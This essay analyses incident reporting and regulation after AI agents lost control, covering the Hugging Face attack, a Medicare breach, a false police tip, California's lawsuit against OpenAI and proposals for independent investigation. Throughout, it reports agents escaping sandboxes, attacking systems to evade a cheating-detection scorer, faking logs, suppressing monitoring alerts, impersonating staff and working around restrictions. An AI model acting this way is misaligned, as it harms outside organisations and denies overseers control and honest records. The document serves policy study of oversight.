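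A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only one of these delays. Under California's 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia two weeks earlier, while Anthropic would have been well within the limit. To shorten the longer wait before discovery, a law would have to make developers watch their agents more closely or search their logs. OpenAI has asked California to require such monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

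OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thinks it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. European banks already have to do this.

### Developers search their own records

OpenAI's disclosure led to others. Anthropic and Meta announced similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly identified incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian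 government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found the Medicare breach by searching its records after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Hugging Face and OpenAI published the warning from the Hugging Face incident, so it reached competitors almost at once, unlike United's warning in 1974.

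But developers had already been warned in May, when METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to internal models for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even so, OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach the following month, and Anthropic did not announce its three breaches until after the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. An attack on a named company is more alarming than a list of test results, even if the behaviour is the same.

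People who search records also tend to miss what they aren't looking for. Anthropic discovered the false tip two months after its first disclosure. It may have missed the tip at first because it was looking for break-ins, and the agent had only filled in a public form.

Some of the lessons were specific enough for other companies to use. Anthropic concluded that most of the behaviour it reported in October was a form of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Another developer can test for this by giving an agent a task it cannot finish. However, Anthropic's report did not name the organisations whose systems the agents entered, which the company said was at the request of some of those affected, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

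### New safeguards

Both companies changed how they work. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had stronger security controls. It also promised more isolated test environments and began to monitor training in real time, with an alarm if a model misuses the internet. Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during training and stopped the automated tests that had produced the false tip.

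OpenAI now seems to notice incidents sooner. It told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. On 20 September another agent escaped during a training run, and OpenAI detected it within minutes, according to California's complaint. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for two hours before staff intervened. In early October, OpenAI reported that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, so faster detection may not last.

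It is hard to say how much of this was due to the prospect of reporting. OpenAI had just lost control of hundreds of agents and had reason to improve its security even if nobody found out. Publicity and the threat of new laws probably added to the pressure. A duty to report incidents can't have contributed much, because the Hugging Face attack did not trigger one in California.

### California sues OpenAI

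California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack in September (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the lawsuit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs of earlier escapes and misled the public about its precautions. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

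The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks.

Bonta wants a court order that would change how OpenAI develops and tests its models, along with penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day on its search. The court could count violations differently, and misleading statements to the public might add many more. Even so, the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

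The lawsuit may lead other companies to disclose less. It cites incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). One is the breach of Australian government systems. Kwon has agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a firm that cares only about penalties would not voluntarily report an incident that nobody else is likely to find. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that offer information voluntarily would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's spokesperson complains that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

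But California is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly concealed. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively. If the court punishes concealment more severely than the incidents themselves, the case could give other developers a reason to be candid, though they may not learn the outcome for years.

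Anthropic published its October report after California had announced its investigation of OpenAI, so the prospect of legal trouble does not stop every company from reporting. The harder test will be whether companies, after seeing how reported incidents are used in the lawsuit, still volunteer ones that no outsider could have found.

### Reportable in Brussels but not in Sacramento

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's deception trigger could have applied.

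Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against that trigger in July. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the company had not said whether they tried to hide their actions. The incident arguably did fall outside a test "designed to elicit" deception, since OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack with limited financial damage fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

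METR's later findings make the deception easier to establish. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR published its report, so California's test required officials to judge whether an incident was reportable before anyone had done the investigation that could establish this. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require it beforehand. They would make unexpected events and clear security failures reportable even if nobody can yet prove deception.

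The EU's threshold is lower, and its code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. GovAI confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack. This doesn't prove that the law required OpenAI to do so, since a company may notify an authority as a precaution. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routinely make developers share what they learn with one another, so the European authorities could know about the attack without other developers benefiting.

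The Medicare case shows that a report can also fail to reach the right people after it arrives. OpenAI chose a poor channel because its staff treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Services Australia then rated the breach "low" in impact, which was reasonable considering only the data. But it was also the first incident of its kind in Australia, and officials responsible for AI policy needed to know that an agent had broken into a government system by itself. The agency's security chief had not contacted the AI Safety Institute when a minister's adviser asked him about it on 19 September. He explained that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach.

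Officials were also worried about publicity. On 18 September, after news that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents elsewhere, the security chief said he would ask the company to agree not to announce the Medicare breach without the agency's consent. An authority can have good reasons to ask for this, especially while a system is still vulnerable. But the portal had already been offline for three days, and other organisations might have wanted to check their own systems.

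In the United States, Anthropic's October disclosures prompted the White House to demand that developers report incidents immediately. A few days later, federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers these incidents whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, and it also covers near misses. He thinks the visa applications, which would not have been reportable in California, look a lot like a control incident.

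### Investigations that depend on consent

GovAI argues that reporting rules should ensure that someone independent investigates serious incidents and near misses. At present, a developer can report an incident, explain it in its own words and decide who else may examine the evidence. Arnold and Llerena wrote, in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that "as far as we know" the only people who examined the Hugging Face attack did so at OpenAI's discretion.

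The outside investigations were still useful. METR found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face partly to learn about the automated scoring system, because it might catch them cheating. At first, their only aim had seemed to be stealing the answers to their test. A developer that believed this might only protect the answers better, and miss that its agents were trying to avoid detection.

GovAI nevertheless considers these investigations too limited and says they left important questions open. METR had set out a more demanding standard in July. It wanted outside researchers to lead investigations, or at least review them in depth, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They would need this access to find out whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A developer has reasons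 to refuse, since its models and data are among its most valuable secrets, and a voluntary investigator can't compel it to grant access.

Most of GovAI's other recommendations would help an investigator. Developers would have to preserve specified data, which matters more if agents can falsify their own logs. Agents would be easier to trace to their developers. The Philadelphia police had no way to trace the false tip to Claude's developer, because Claude had left the name and contact fields blank. Developers would also have to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, then plan how to correct the causes and share what they had learned.

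Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create an investigator modelled on the NTSB, with the power to demand documents and testimony. California's experience suggests this power may not be enough. Bonta already has subpoena power, and he alleges that OpenAI gave him little when he used it. But he is also gathering evidence for a lawsuit, so the company has reason to let its lawyers decide what to hand over. A separate safety investigator might learn more, as in aviation. GovAI's proposal to test safe harbours for early, candid reports would serve the same purpose.

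### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Some people think the companies did well without being forced. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued that companies would solve AI safety in the open rather than in secret. OpenAI also published much more than SB 53 would have required. It wrote a detailed technical account and let outsiders publish their own.

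*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) makes a more general argument from two November reports. Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published reports although no law required them to, and Trajectory described its own failures in detail. Epoch proposed that evaluators should get consent before testing, monitor agents during tests and report fully afterwards.

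Neely thinks each organisation was honest because it knew the other would publish. He compares this with shipping, where insurers paid for hull inspections long before governments regulated safety, and expects AI rules to develop from reports like these. He admits that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

His explanation fits the Hugging Face case well. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent. It doesn't fit the Medicare breach or the false tip, because the victims did not know that an AI agent was involved. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic came forward anyway, but they also chose when to do so, and both took months. Reuters notes that developers have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

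In *The Courtesy Regime*, harmoniousdiscourse accepts that OpenAI and Hugging Face both behaved well by prevailing norms, but objects that no standards exist and that either company could have kept quiet. Branch argues that voluntary practices cannot replace public rules for a technology whose failures reach far beyond the company that made it. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. Such a rule would also reduce the disadvantage to OpenAI of disclosing more than its competitors.

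### The incidents nobody has reported

All of these cases are known because somebody found and disclosed them, so they can't show how often agents misbehave or what share of incidents companies disclose. OpenAI's figures come closest. If it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and reported 27 incidents publicly, it had disclosed about a third at most. But that counts only the incidents OpenAI knew about. Nobody has independently reviewed a random sample of a frontier developer's logs, as the hospital studies did with patients' records.

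The delays of 81 and 83 days are also misleading because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. If an agent broke into another system in June and nobody has noticed, that delay is already longer but is not counted. OpenAI's search went back only to November 2025, so it would not find earlier incidents.

If a developer has disclosed no incidents, its agents may have behaved well, or it may not have looked for incidents. Few companies can spend half a million dollars a day on a search. Matias and Zhang say developers also struggle to observe incidents involving models whose weights are public. According to Mint, an AI systems expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. This is plausible, but it is not an estimate of how many there have been.

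The known incidents did fairly little damage, which may or may not be typical. Serious damage is harder to overlook, so the hidden incidents could be mostly minor. But a company that loses important data may assume that human criminals were responsible and never think to ask an AI developer. Hugging Face recognised that an AI agent had attacked it, but unlike most organisations, it specialises in AI.
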